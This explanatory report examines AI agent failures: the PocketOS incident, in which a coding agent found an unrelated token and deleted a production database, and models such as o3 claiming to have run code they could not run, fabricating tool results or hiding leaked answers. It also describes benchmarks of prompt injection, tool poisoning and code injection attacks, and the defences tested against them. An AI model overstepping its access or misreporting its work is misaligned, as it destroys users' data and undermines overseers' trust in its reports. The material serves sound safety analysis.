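The repaired service requires authentication and no longer accepts commands in the address. Few people were exposed. Microsoft states that the affected code was never in a release on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. The Hacker News (2026) corrects this, reporting that two pre-release builds on PyPI, 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2, contained the code, although the stable release, 0.4.2.2, never did. An ordinary installation command selects the stable release.

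Microsoft recommends running agents that browse the web under a separate user account or in a container or virtual machine, and requiring a login for every sensitive service on the computer, including those that accept only local connections.

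## A deleted production database and the software that carried out the deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small software company. The attacks on Semantic Kernel needed hostile text and a programming mistake, but nobody has reported an attacker or a malformed tool call in this case. The agent sent a valid request with a valid token, and the hosting company's software carried it out.

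PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and customer records. It was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and had chosen Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. The company kept its data on a volume, a storage disk, at the cloud provider Railway.

The fullest account comes from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted on X the next day. The agent was working in staging, an environment for testing changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It found a Railway token in a file unrelated to the task and used it to delete a volume that held production data, the data customers were using. The volume's backups disappeared too, and the newest backup PocketOS could still find was three months old. Railway recovered the missing data within three days,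 although early reports described the loss as permanent.

### The command the model proposed

Crane and Railway both published the command, which looks like this without the web address:

```
curl -X POST (address of Railway's API) \
  -H "Authorization: Bearer (token)" \
  -d '{"query":"mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: \"3d2c42fb-...\") }"}'
```

`curl` is a standard program for sending web requests. The second line supplies the token, and the third contains the request for Railway to delete the volume with that identifier. A "mutation" is an operation that changes data.

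At this stage, the only checks were the model's training and the instructions in its context. Crane writes that the instructions included Cursor's system prompt and rules PocketOS had written for the project. The agent later quoted a rule against "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly requested them. `curl` is not a git command, so the rule's wording did not cover this deletion, although its purpose clearly did.

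A broader rule would still have been only text, as Crane acknowledges: "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing." Codex backs up its written limits with a sandbox, but nobody has described a similar safeguard for PocketOS's rules.

The conversation isn't public, so outsiders can't check the full rules or find out how the agent obtained the volume's identifier. Railway says it was a production volume, while the agent later wrote that it had meant to delete a staging volume. The agent may have picked up the wrong identifier, or staging may have been using the production volume.

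### What Cursor let through

Cursor's harness received the tool call and passed the command to a shell. Cursor's *Agent Security* explains that sensitive actions need the user's approval by default, while reading files does not. According to Cursor, the approval prompt for a terminal command shows the full command, so a user could have noticed the word `volumeDelete`. Cursor also has a sandbox that blocks network access by default, so `curl` could not have reached Railway from inside it.

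The request did reach Railway, which leaves a few explanations:

- The user had chosen Run Everything, a mode in which commands run without approval.
- `curl` was on the user's allowlist, so it skipped the sandbox and ran immediately.
- The user had allowed network access in the sandbox.
- Somebody approved the command.
- Cursor's own check failed.

Crane doesn't specify the mode in his post. He accuses Cursor of failing to provide the "Destructive Guardrails" it advertises, and he lists earlier failures. In December 2025, for example, a Cursor team member acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode, which is supposed to keep the agent from changing anything until the user approves. This history makes a fault in Cursor plausible, but doesn't show that one occurred at PocketOS. Without knowing the approval setting, we can't tell whether a safeguard failed or somebody had turned it off.

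Cursor and Anthropic might be able to settle this. ABC News asked both for comment, but Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (29 April 2026) reports that neither replied. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) also notes that neither company had made a statement.

Cursor has since changed its modes. From version 3.6, the default is Auto-review, in which a language model screens commands that are not on the allowlist and cannot run in the sandbox. It checks whether a command is safe and matches the user's request. It should catch a deletion that nobody requested, though it can make mistakes too.

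### A token with more power than its owner knew

Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the incident, that the agent found the token on the developer's own computer, so the shell apparently ran `curl` there. A shell checks whether a user may start a program, but it can't check whether a web request will destroy a business's data.

The agent could not have sent a valid request without access to the token. Cursor lets users block the agent's access to chosen files, and a setting documented in August 2026 makes the agent ask before reading anything outside the project folder. By default, it can still read those files without asking. The setting would have made no difference if the token was inside the project folder, but it isn't public whether it was. A credential vault like the one in Managed Agents would have kept the token off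 the disk.

Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains for PocketOS's services. He writes that he would never have stored it if he had known it could delete volumes. He also claims that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it has unlimited access, and that customers cannot restrict tokens by operation, environment or resource.

Abdelwahab's account contradicts part of this. Railway already had narrower tokens, and the one on the developer's machine was of the broadest kind. Railway's *Public API* describes the options:

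| Token | What it reaches | Could it have deleted the volume? |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Everything the user can access | Yes, and the agent found one of these |
| Workspace | One workspace | Yes, if the volume was in that workspace |
| Project | One environment in one project | Only if the token was for the volume's environment |
| OAuth | Whatever the user grants to an outside application | Only if the user had granted that power |

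Crane was therefore wrong about environments but had a point about operations. Railway's documentation distinguishes the first three tokens by the resources they can access, and mentions no version that can only change domains. A project token for staging would have stopped this deletion, but one for production, which Crane might have needed to manage the domains his customers used, might not have.

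Railway accepts some of the blame for the choice of token. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the right scope obvious, and that the easiest way to create one gave it too much access. By August 2026, Railway was telling users, "Choose the narrowest token that does the job."

### What Railway's API did with the request

Railway's API authenticated the token and deleted the volume. Abdelwahab summarises the rule it followed as "you authenticate, you call a mutation, the mutation runs". Companies rely on this rule to automate deployments, and the API treated the agent's request like one from a deployment script. Nothing in the request showed that a language model had written it or that nobody had asked for a deletion.

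Crane complains that the API required no confirmation, and Railway doesn't dispute this. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard, the website where they manage their services, had 48 hours to change their minds. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the agent had used a "legacy endpoint" without this delay. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a forum thread started by sungkhum, a company representative also says that the grace period applied to deletions from the dashboard but not to the API operation that the agent called.

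Railway added the 48-hour delay to API deletions within a week and announced the change on 1 May in *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026). Crane had asked instead for a confirmation that an agent cannot complete. His suggestions included typing the volume's name and approving the deletion by text message or email. An agent can type a name as easily as an identifier, so only approval by message would meet his condition, and only if the agent couldn't read the messages. Requiring this approval would also interrupt every script that deletes temporary volumes without a person present.

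A delay lets those scripts keep working, but it helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time. One would have been enough for PocketOS, because Crane contacted Railway within 10 minutes.

Abdelwahab writes that the issue "can't happen moving forward". This is reasonable for immediate deletion through `volumeDelete`, but too strong for data loss in general, because a user can also wipe a volume, which erases its contents without deleting it. In *Production Data Loss* (2026), a thread by muckenhammer-create, a support reply from May offers 48 hours to restore a deleted volume but no such option for a wiped one. An account token also still permits any other API action its owner could take.

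### How the data came back

Crane and Railway described the backups differently. Crane wrote that Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, where they protected against almost nothing, and quoted the line "wiping a volume deletes all backups" from its documentation. According to Abdelwahab, Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not the customer has set up backups. He adds that the API call triggered a chain of deletions that made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard.

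Both accounts can be true, because the backups that PocketOS could see disappeared while Railway still had data it could restore. But a backup is much less useful when the customer doesn't know about it, and more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible.

Crane and Cooper told ABC News that the restoration took 30 minutes once the chief executive was involved. Abdelwahab reports that the customer has all of its data again. On Saturday, before the restoration, people arrived to collect rental cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

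Some reports still describe the loss as it appeared that Saturday. *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (Jacobs, 2026) describes the data from the months since the old backup as permanently lost and doesn't mention the recovery. In November 2026, the AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* still listed "significant data loss". The AI Incident Database does note that Railway helped recover the data.

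Railway now delays the deletion of backups as well, but in December 2026 Railway's *Backups* still carried the warning that Crane had quoted. To protect against losing the volume itself, Railway recommends logical dumps, which are exports of a database's contents. Keeping these with another provider, under a separate password, also protects a customer if somebody misuses a Railway account token.

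### Why the confession is not a log

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain itself. It replied that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane presents the reply as "the agent on the record, in writing". heise online's *AI agent deletes data* describes the reply as including "an almost minute-by-minute log", although the text Crane published contains no times.

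The reply is new model output, and it can describe the earlier tool calls accurately if they are still in the model's context. For instance, the agent wrote that Crane had never asked it to delete anything, which a transcript could confirm.

The statement "I guessed" is harder to confirm because it gives a cause for an earlier output. It may be correct, and any reasoning text saved from before the deletion would help to check it. But a model that receives a record of a disaster and a demand for an explanation is likely to produce an apology with plausible reasons, whatever led to the command. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* calls such models "obsequious". An investigator could send the same transcript and question to the model 20 times to see whether the explanations conflict, but agreement among them would not show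 that they were correct.

In July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. When questioned, it made a similar confession, saying it had panicked (Fortune, 2025). People often give panic as a reason for a mistake, so a model trained on human writing could produce that explanation even if nothing like panic had caused the deletion.

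Several records could establish what happened at PocketOS:

- Cursor's transcript would show which files the agent read, the order of its tool calls and, ideally, whether anyone approved the command.
- Process records on the developer's computer could show when `curl` started and which program started it.
- Railway's request log could show when the request arrived, which token it used and how the API responded.
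- Railway's storage records could show when the volume disappeared and when it came back.

Crane and Railway have published the command but not these records. Their accounts of the command are fairly reliable, because they agree on it while blaming each other for much of the rest. The often repeated figure of nine seconds is less informative because Crane doesn't say when the count began.

A later complaint about Railway's own agent shows why such records matter. In May 2026, danniel-porto reported in the thread *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* (2026) that the agent said it had erased a volume. Railway's support bot pointed out that the user's screenshots showed the change as "Discarded", which meant that Railway had never applied it. Railway's agent prepares destructive changes for a person to review, so it could report a deletion that the platform had not carried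 out.

### Four places to stop one deletion

"The AI deleted it" is a fair summary of what set off the incident, but it leaves out most of what made the deletion possible. A different outcome at any one of these points would have been enough to prevent the loss:

| Where | What could have stopped the deletion | Who could have arranged it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Reporting the credential mismatch and asking the user | Anthropic through training, Cursor and PocketOS through instructions | The model may behave differently next time |
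| Harness | Asking for approval, or blocking network access | Cursor and the user who chose the settings | The user may approve without reading |
| Token | Keeping it away from the agent, or limiting it to staging | PocketOS and Railway | Some tasks need access to production |
| API | Delaying the deletion, or confirming it with a person | Railway | Nobody may notice before the delay ends |

Crane called the incident a failure of Cursor, of Railway and of the backup design, and left the question of the model's responsibility for a later article. Cooper described a "rogue customer AI" that someone had "granted" a token with full permissions, which puts most of the responsibility on the customer's side. According to Information Age, Crane replied "Didn't give it access, it found it" to some social media users who also blamed PocketOS for giving the agent too much access.

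Crane's reply accurately describes his intentions, but an agent that can read a file can use a token stored in it. PocketOS was responsible for where it kept the token. Railway shares responsibility for the token's permissions, because it made the broadest option the easiest to choose.

The strongest argument against Railway is that its API deleted data without a delay. The company already considered a 48-hour delay necessary for people using its dashboard, and it extended that protection to the API within days of the incident. Before then, a faulty script or a tired engineer could have caused the same loss. Cursor's share of the responsibility depends on the approval setting, which nobody has published.

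These shares don't have to add up to 100 per cent. If a delay would have prevented the loss, and so would a cautious model, then the absence of either one fully explains what could have been different. It is convenient for a company that sells either an API or a model to blame only the other.

### Why the model's choice still matters

The chance that a task ends in a loss like this one is a product of four probabilities:

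$$P = m \times h \times c \times a$$

Here $m$ is the chance that the model proposes a destructive command nobody requested, and $h$ is the chance that the harness then lets it run. $c$ is the chance that a command that runs has a sufficiently powerful credential, and $a$ is the chance that the service then carries it out irreversibly.

Suppose that $m$ is 1 in 100,000 and that developers give their agents 50,000 tasks a day. If the other three probabilities are all 1, a loss happens every two days on average. If each of those three is reduced to 1 in 10, a loss happens about every five and a half years. These numbers are invented, but they show how much protection ordinary software can add without any change to the model.

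Because a powerful token was on disk and the API deleted data immediately, only the model and Cursor's approval settings were left to protect PocketOS. If those settings let every command run, the model's choice was the last protection. By the same formula, a user in that position gains as much from a tenfold reduction in $m$ as from a tenfold improvement in any of the other checks.

Training also helps with actions that no delay can reverse, such as sending a confidential email, and it affects how well the other limits work. When the PocketOS agent's credentials didn't match, it searched for another token instead of stopping to ask. An agent that treats missing access as a problem to solve can get around the limits on a carefully restricted token if a more powerful one is stored on the same computer.

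## A model that said it had run code when it had no tool

The PocketOS agent's "confession" was weak evidence about causes, but the deletion it described had happened. In April 2025, the research lab Transluce published tests in which a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 described actions it had never taken. The model had no tool for running code, yet in 71 transcripts it claimed to have run code on its own laptop, outside ChatGPT.

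OpenAI has since replaced o3 with several generations of models, so the tests are poor evidence about current ones. They are still a useful example because o3 had no tool and therefore could not have run the code.

### How Transluce found 71 examples

Transluce's *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025) draws on more than 1,000 conversations. People wrote the prompts for some of them. In the others, a second language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote the user's messages, with instructions to draw out false claims about actions. These messages could include a question about how o3 had obtained an answer, followed by requests for details.

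Few people would read 1,000 long transcripts closely, so the researchers used automated classifiers and Docent, their own program that uses a language model to search and group transcripts. With these tools, they found that the laptop story kept recurring.

Dividing 71 by 1,000 gives about 7 per cent, but this is not the chance that an ordinary user would have met the claim, because the total depends on what the investigators asked. To take invented numbers, suppose that o3 mentioned a laptop only when somebody asked how it had calculated a number, and then in a tenth of conversations. If 700 of 1,000 test conversations included that question, the researchers would find about 70 examples. If only 5 in 1,000 ordinary conversations included it, users would meet the claim about once in 2,000 conversations. The total also depends on what the search caught, and it leaves out false claims of running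 code that didn't involve a laptop.

An estimate for ordinary users requires a sample of ordinary conversations. OpenAI's method for this, Deployment Simulation, replays earlier conversations using an unreleased model, with privacy protections. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) reports that the method improved the company's estimates of how models behave after release. Transluce's approach is better for discovering behaviours, particularly rare ones.

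### A prime number and a lost Python session

In one conversation, a user asked o3 for a random prime number. The model gave a long number and said it had tested whether the number was prime. When the user asked for details, o3 described a check with SymPy, a Python library for mathematics, and displayed what looked like the program's output, including running times. The number was divisible by 3. When the user pointed this out, o3 blamed a copying mistake. It said it had found a real prime but could no longer recover it because it had closed the Python session.

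Arithmetic is enough to disprove the first story. No prime larger than 3 is divisible by 3, and a working test would have rejected the number immediately, so the displayed output did not come from testing it. But arithmetic can't disprove the second story, in which the program tested a different number and the error came later. The setup of the conversation rules out both:

1. *There was no tool.* The request to the model offered no way to run code, so no harness was waiting to turn its output into an action.
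2. *There was no tool call.* The model produced an ordinary message, and any Python code in it was only text for the user to read.
3. *There was no tool result.* No program returned any text between the user's question and the model's answer. The model generated the "output" and the running times itself, one token at a time.

The first point is enough on its own. No laptop was connected to the model. OpenAI's computers were doing calculations to run the model, and a model can do some arithmetic while producing text, but neither is the same as starting Python and using it to test a number.

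The released version of o3 had a Python tool in ChatGPT, so "I checked this in Python" could have been true there, although the program would have run in one of OpenAI's containers, not on a laptop. A user who sees only the final message cannot tell whether the model ran code. A correct answer doesn't prove that it did, because models can often multiply two numbers correctly without running any code.

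### Why a model might invent a tool

Transluce proposed several explanations. They remain hypotheses, because outsiders could not retrain o3 to test them.

Some possible explanations apply to language models in general. Models learn from text by people who ran code on their laptops, and may continue in the same style. They also tend to agree with users, so when asked "What did your program print?" they may answer as if there had been a program. A model that had a code tool during training may also behave as though it still has one when a developer leaves it out.

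These explanations don't account for Transluce's finding that false claims of having used a code tool were more common in OpenAI's o-series reasoning models than in its GPT models. Transluce therefore suggested two further causes, both related to how reasoning models work.

One possible cause is reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI confirms that it trained the o-series with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought, the reasoning text that a model generates before its answer. If the reward depends only on a correct final answer, the model can sometimes earn it by guessing confidently, but never by admitting that it doesn't know. Writing out an imaginary program might also help the model reach correct answers on some tasks. OpenAI's description doesn't confirm that this training caused the false claims.

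The other possible explanation is missing reasoning. OpenAI's service removed o3's chain of thought from the context between turns. When a user asked how o3 had found the prime, the model no longer had the text that led to its answer and may have made up a plausible story. This could explain the excuses that followed, but not a false claim in the first answer, before any reasoning had been removed. A researcher with access to the model could test this by keeping the reasoning in the context and asking the same questions.

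### Newer models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, describes a chat session in which an early training snapshot rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game. The snapshot produced two candidate strategies and reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively". It could not have run either strategy, because the session had no tool for running code.

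Anthropic examined this reply with a natural language autoencoder, which translates a model's internal activity into words. The translation included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session", which suggests that the snapshot was not simply confused about what had happened, although such translations can be wrong. The missing tool alone establishes that the code did not run. The example can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because Anthropic chose it from transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged as concerning.

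*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports how often models avoided fabrication when a prompt asked for an ability they didn't have in that conversation. Mythos Preview avoided it in 84.8 per cent of cases, compared with 26.0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Models before Mythos Preview often wrote an imitation tool call followed by an imitation result, as if a shell or database had responded. Mythos Preview more often said that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative.

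Digital Applied (2026) gives figures from Anthropic's June system card for a different test, in which a model has to summarise a coding session with failing tests and unfinished features. The September card also includes the share of training episodes in which the model's final report contradicts what it did.

| Test | Older model | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricates when asked to use a missing ability (*Honesty & Hallucinations*) | Opus 4.6: 74.0% | Mythos Preview: 15.2% |
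| Writes a dishonest summary of a failed coding session (Digital Applied) | Sonnet 4.6: 65.2% | Fable 5: 4.6%; Opus 4.8: 3.7% |
| Final report contradicts its actions, in comparable training episodes (Anthropic) | Opus 4.6: 0.59% | Mythos 5.1: 0.18% |

The rows measure different things. The first two use situations that encourage a model to make something up, while the third covers training episodes of all kinds, including those where the model succeeded and had no failure to lie about. For example, a model that failed in 5 per cent of its sessions and lied about 4 per cent of those failures would have lied in only 0.2 per cent of all sessions. Anthropic built the classifier in the third row to flag only clear-cut cases, so the true rate is probably higher than 0.18 per cent.

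The large improvement in all three rows suggests that current models invent tools less readily than o3 did. But at a rate of 0.18 per cent, an agent that works on 10,000 tasks would still produce about 18 false reports, and each might look just like an accurate one.

False reports also occur when a model has tools. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026) collects bug reports from users of Anthropic's coding agent. In one, the model invented output after the harness had cancelled part of a batch of tool calls. In another, it described the results of parallel tasks that hadn't finished. Because these are complaints, they don't show how often this happens. Such reports are harder to check than o3's because the tool exists and the log contains a real tool call. An investigator has to check whether a result came back, and whether it did so before the model described it.

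### Actions that the final message leaves out

A report can also be misleading because it is incomplete. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The agent runs `rm -r reports` to clear space, repairs the test and ends with the message "The test now passes." The message is true, but the user doesn't learn that the agent deleted a folder.

Anthropic tests for one kind of omission by giving models coding tasks whose solution is already in the container, for example in a newer copy of the same software. The model can find the solution without breaking out of its sandbox, and Anthropic checks whether it tells the user where the answer came from. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 used a leaked answer without disclosing it 70.1 per cent of the time. The sample was small, and copying a fix is much less serious than deleting a folder. But the result shows that a model can do well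 on tests for invented actions and still leave out something the user would want to know.

Sometimes a model cannot report an action because its context contains no record of it. A harness can run its own scripts without adding them to the context, and a malicious API router can insert a command into one response and then remove all trace of it from the next request.

There are four possible combinations of report and action, and different records identify them:

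| | The action ran | The action did not run |
|---|---|---|
| The model reports it | **Accurate report.** The log has a tool call and a matching result, and the execution environment has a trace, such as a changed file. | **Fabricated action.** The request offered no such tool, or the log has no call or no matching result, and the environment has no trace. |
| The model does not report it | **Omission.** The log or the environment shows the action, but the final message doesn't mention it. | **No action.** A complete record from the environment covers the whole period and shows nothing. |

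Checking each statement in the final message against the log can reveal fabricated actions but not omissions. To find omissions, a reviewer has to start with the log and look for actions missing from the message. "No action" is the hardest of the four to prove, because a gap in the records looks the same as a period when nothing happened. For o3 it was easy to prove, because it had no tool that could run the code.

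OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method for training models to report when they have broken instructions or taken unintended shortcuts. These reports could reveal some omissions that a user would not have thought to look for. But such a confession, like the PocketOS agent's, needs to be checked against the records.

### What a log can miss

A harness may record that it sent a request but not what happened afterwards. In the AI Village, a project in which AI agents work on open-ended goals, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists over two weeks. According to AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, the agents had invented most of the addresses, and only a few dozen emails reached a person. Counting attempts would give several times the number of people contacted. A mail service can accept a message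 before it detects that the address doesn't exist, so confirmation from the recipient's mail server, or a reply, is better evidence that the message arrived.

A tool result can also be fictional. In some of Anthropic's safety tests, an investigator model writes the tool results itself, and no command runs. The transcript still contains a tool call and a matching result, and the model under test may accurately report what it received. Only someone who knows what produced the result can tell that no command ran. A transcript can mislead in the same way when a faulty harness returns "success" without checking.

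With a server-executed tool, such as Anthropic's web search, the customer cannot inspect the machine that ran it. If the tool fetched a page from the customer's own website, the site's access log might independently confirm the request. Otherwise, the customer has only the provider's record.

The reverse is true when the customer runs the tools. OpenAI says it monitors all tool-using inference in its external deployment of GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour. But if a command runs on a customer's laptop, OpenAI doesn't receive the laptop's own record of which files changed.

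If the logs are on the same computer as the agent, a command could also alter or delete them. A company that wants to rely on its logs should therefore send copies to a system that the agent's account cannot change.

When the records are poor, a user can still test whether an agent can run commands. The user puts a long random number in a file, without showing it to the model, and asks for the file's SHA-256 hash, a 256-bit value calculated from its contents. The chance of guessing the hash is 1 in $2^{256}$, so a correct answer means some program read the file. With no tool, o3 could only have made up a string of the right length. The test confirms only one action, and the agent could still invent the next result.

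## Experiments that change the harness or the model

In a test environment, researchers can repeat the same task with one component replaced to see how much of an agent's risk comes from the model and how much from the software around it. A single incident can't show this. PocketOS lost its database with one model in one harness, and nobody can rerun the incident with a different model.

### Changing one part at a time

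The basic design is a grid, with models along one side and harnesses along the other. Researchers give every combination the same tasks, starting files, tools and attacks, and count how often something harmful happens. If $R(M,H)$ is that rate for model $M$ in harness $H$, then

$$R(M,H_2)-R(M,H_1) \qquad\text{and}\qquad R(M_2,H)-R(M_1,H)$$

are the effect of changing the harness for a fixed model, and the effect of changing the model in a fixed harness. The harness effect may be large for one model and small for another. A result for a single model therefore doesn't automatically apply to the next one.

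Keeping everything else the same is difficult. Each harness has its own tools, system prompt and rules for retrying failed calls, so replacing the harness changes all of these at once. Models also give different outputs from run to run. With 200 tasks and success rates near 50 per cent, a gap of less than about 10 percentage points between two combinations could be due to chance, if one treats their results as independent samples.

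Replaying recorded model outputs, as in the API router experiment, removes this variation, but it tests only how a harness handles a given tool call. It does not test the other half of Ruan's formula, in which the harness builds the context that leads to the call.

### Eight models in eight harnesses

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling...*, report the largest grid. The latest version of their benchmark, RAS-Eval, runs eight models in each of eight harnesses, including AutoGen, LangChain, OpenCode and an open-source agent called Hermes. It has 200 normal tasks and 800 attack tasks, divided equally among four attacks:

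- *Indirect prompt injection* puts a hostile instruction in text that a tool returns, such as a web page.
- *Tool poisoning* puts the instruction in a tool's description.
- *Skill code injection* hides harmful code in an add-on package, whose instructions may present the code as a required check.
- *Tool code injection* hides harmful code inside a tool that has an innocent description.

A hostile instruction in a web page or tool description normally enters the model's context, where the model has a chance to reject it. An add-on's code enters the context only if the agent opens the file. A tool's code usually doesn't enter the context at all, because most harnesses give the model only the tool's schema.

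Each run uses its own container, with a local server standing in for the attacker's. An attack counts as successful only if it causes a specified effect, such as a secret reaching that server. The researchers check the environment throughout the run because a script can create a forbidden folder and delete it before the task ends. In one set of runs, attacks using hidden tool code succeeded every time, but the researchers detected none of them when they judged the same runs from the tool calls alone.

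These are the attack success rates for two of the models in two of the harnesses:

| Attack | Qwen3.6-27B in AutoGen | Qwen3.6-27B in Hermes | GLM-5.2 in AutoGen | GLM-5.2 in Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | 72.5% | 5.0% | 18.0% | 0.5% |
| Tool poisoning | 87.5% | 59.0% | 53.5% | 32.5% |
| Skill code injection | 99.5% | 85.5% | 95.0% | 17.5% |
| Tool code injection | 100.0% | 99.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

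With the same weights, Qwen's rate for indirect prompt injection fell from 72.5 per cent in AutoGen to 5.0 per cent in Hermes. Qwen still met 73.0 per cent of the tasks' requirements in Hermes, compared with 83.1 per cent in AutoGen.

Some other low attack success rates are less impressive. Across all four attacks, the rate for Mistral-Small-3.2 in Hermes was only 11.2 per cent, but the model also met only 12.2 per cent of the requirements. An agent that does almost nothing rarely does harm, so Fu and colleagues also report a secure completion rate, in which a task earns credit only if the attack on it failed. For indirect prompt injection, moving from AutoGen to Hermes raises this rate from 21.0 to 68.9 per cent for Qwen but lowers it from 24.6 to 7.5 per cent for Mistral.

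Changing the model can matter as much as changing the harness. In AutoGen, indirect prompt injection succeeded in 18.0 per cent of tasks against GLM-5.2 and 90.0 per cent against DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This comparison is less fair, though, because the researchers had refined their attacks using DeepSeek-V4-Pro and two other models, but not GLM-5.2. When they later refined attacks against GLM-5.2 too, success rates rose substantially for three of the four attack types.

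Neither change helps in the bottom row of the table, because the harmful code runs when the harness calls the tool, and calling it is a reasonable step in the user's task. In the benchmark, the user has already installed the malicious tool, so these figures don't estimate how often an ordinary user would suffer such an attack.

The comparison tests each harness as a whole, so a developer can't tell from the table which feature of Hermes to copy. To make the harnesses more alike, the researchers wrote a shared set of file and command tools for LangChain and AutoGen, which lacked their own. But OpenCode kept its built-in tools, and each harness kept its own way of parsing output and running the loop.

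A smaller experiment in the same paper gets closer to single features. The researchers kept OpenCode and the model fixed and added one defence at a time. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the attack success rates were:

| Added defence | Indirect prompt injection | Tool poisoning | Skill code injection | Tool code injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 90.5% | 94.5% | 100.0% |
| ClawGuard, which blocks tool calls that break set rules | 80.0% | 92.5% | 54.0% | 100.0% |
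| Prompt Detector, which warns the model about suspicious text | 29.5% | 61.0% | 89.5% | 99.5% |
| Scan & Repair, which inspects and rewrites tool and add-on code before the task | 90.5% | 91.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% |

Prompt Detector and Scan & Repair each work well against the attacks they were designed for and do little against the others. Both probably look better here than they would in practice, because the same people designed the defenses and the attacks. Both also use the same language model as the agent, so a model that had followed a hostile instruction could detect that instruction when the harness sent it a different prompt.

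### One model with five levels of protection

*SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested fewer combinations but controlled them more closely. It used one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, with and without its reasoning mode, in three harnesses. *ReAct* alternates reasoning and tool calls for up to five steps. *Multi-Agent* adds a critic that can send an action back for revision. *Self-Evolving* extends ReAct with a memory of skills that it refines as it works.

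The researchers ran each harness with five levels of protection. They used 200 tasks from Agent-SafetyBench, a collection of tasks with safety risks. The agent attempted each task once without an attack and once under each of five attacks, for a total of 1,200 runs per configuration and 36,000 overall.

The strongest protection, SafeHarness, adds four mechanisms to the agent loop:

1. It filters incoming text, including tool results, and labels each piece with its source.
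2. It gives each proposed tool call a risk score. A call to `drop_database` scores 0.95 out of 1, for example. The harness approves low scores, blocks high ones and sends the rest to a judge model.
3. It gives each tool a permission that expires after a set time or number of uses, and blocks any tool whose description has changed since its registration.
4. It saves the state of the environment at intervals. After detecting an attack, it restores the last saved state and takes the riskiest tools away from the agent until a run of safe actions has restored trust.

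Without the reasoning mode, the attack success rates were:

| Protection | ReAct | Multi-Agent | Self-Evolving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 39.4% | 60.9% |
| Safety instructions in the system prompt | 38.7% | 29.2% | 53.0% |
| Filter on inputs and outputs | 45.0% | 34.8% | 56.9% |
| Pattern detection and a reasoning audit | 44.8% | 33.9% | 55.3% |
| SafeHarness | 26.4% | 20.2% | 38.0% |

Within each column, only the protection changes, while the model, the loop and the tasks stay the same. In ReAct, SafeHarness nearly halves the attack success rate, and the share of tasks that get a meaningful response falls only from 95.3 to 94.3 per cent. That share falls more in Multi-Agent, from 86.5 to 77.9 per cent. The top row shows the three loops without any protection, and their rates differ by more than 20 points.

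The system prompt did better than both intermediate checks, even though instructions can't block a tool call. A harness can therefore reduce risk by changing which tool calls the model requests, as well as by blocking them.

The study has two weaknesses. The tools were simulated, so no attack damaged a real system. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, also served both as the judge inside SafeHarness and as the grader of the finished runs, so it is likely to give good marks to a defence that blocks whatever it considers unsafe. Lin and colleagues tried to limit this bias with rule-based checks, but RAS-Eval gives a reason for caution about using language models as graders. RAS-Eval tested four mild changes to the records of finished runs, such as adding a false summary or deleting the agent's reasoning. In about a quarter of the runs, at least one of these changes reversed the grader's security verdict,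 although the agent's actions were the same.

*SAFEHARNESS* also provides little evidence about models, since it tested only DeepSeek-V3.2. Turning on the reasoning mode raised the unprotected rate in ReAct from 49.2 to 56.2 per cent, but this only changed how the same model was run, and the effect might not hold for other models.

In a third study, Ruan and colleagues kept the agent's weights fixed and changed its defences automatically, by having other language models study failed runs and rewrite parts of the harness. On tasks not used in that process, indirect prompt injection attacks succeeded 1.0 per cent of the time, and direct attacks, in which the user's own request is hostile, succeeded 15.4 per cent of the time. The higher rate for direct attacks makes sense because a harness can treat every web page as untrusted but has to let the user give instructions.

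### Different models in weakened sandboxes

All of these attacks involve an outsider. Anthropic has also tested what models do when nobody is attacking. Its test, Siren, gives a model a routine task in an intentionally weakened sandbox, with something outside it that would help the model finish (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*).

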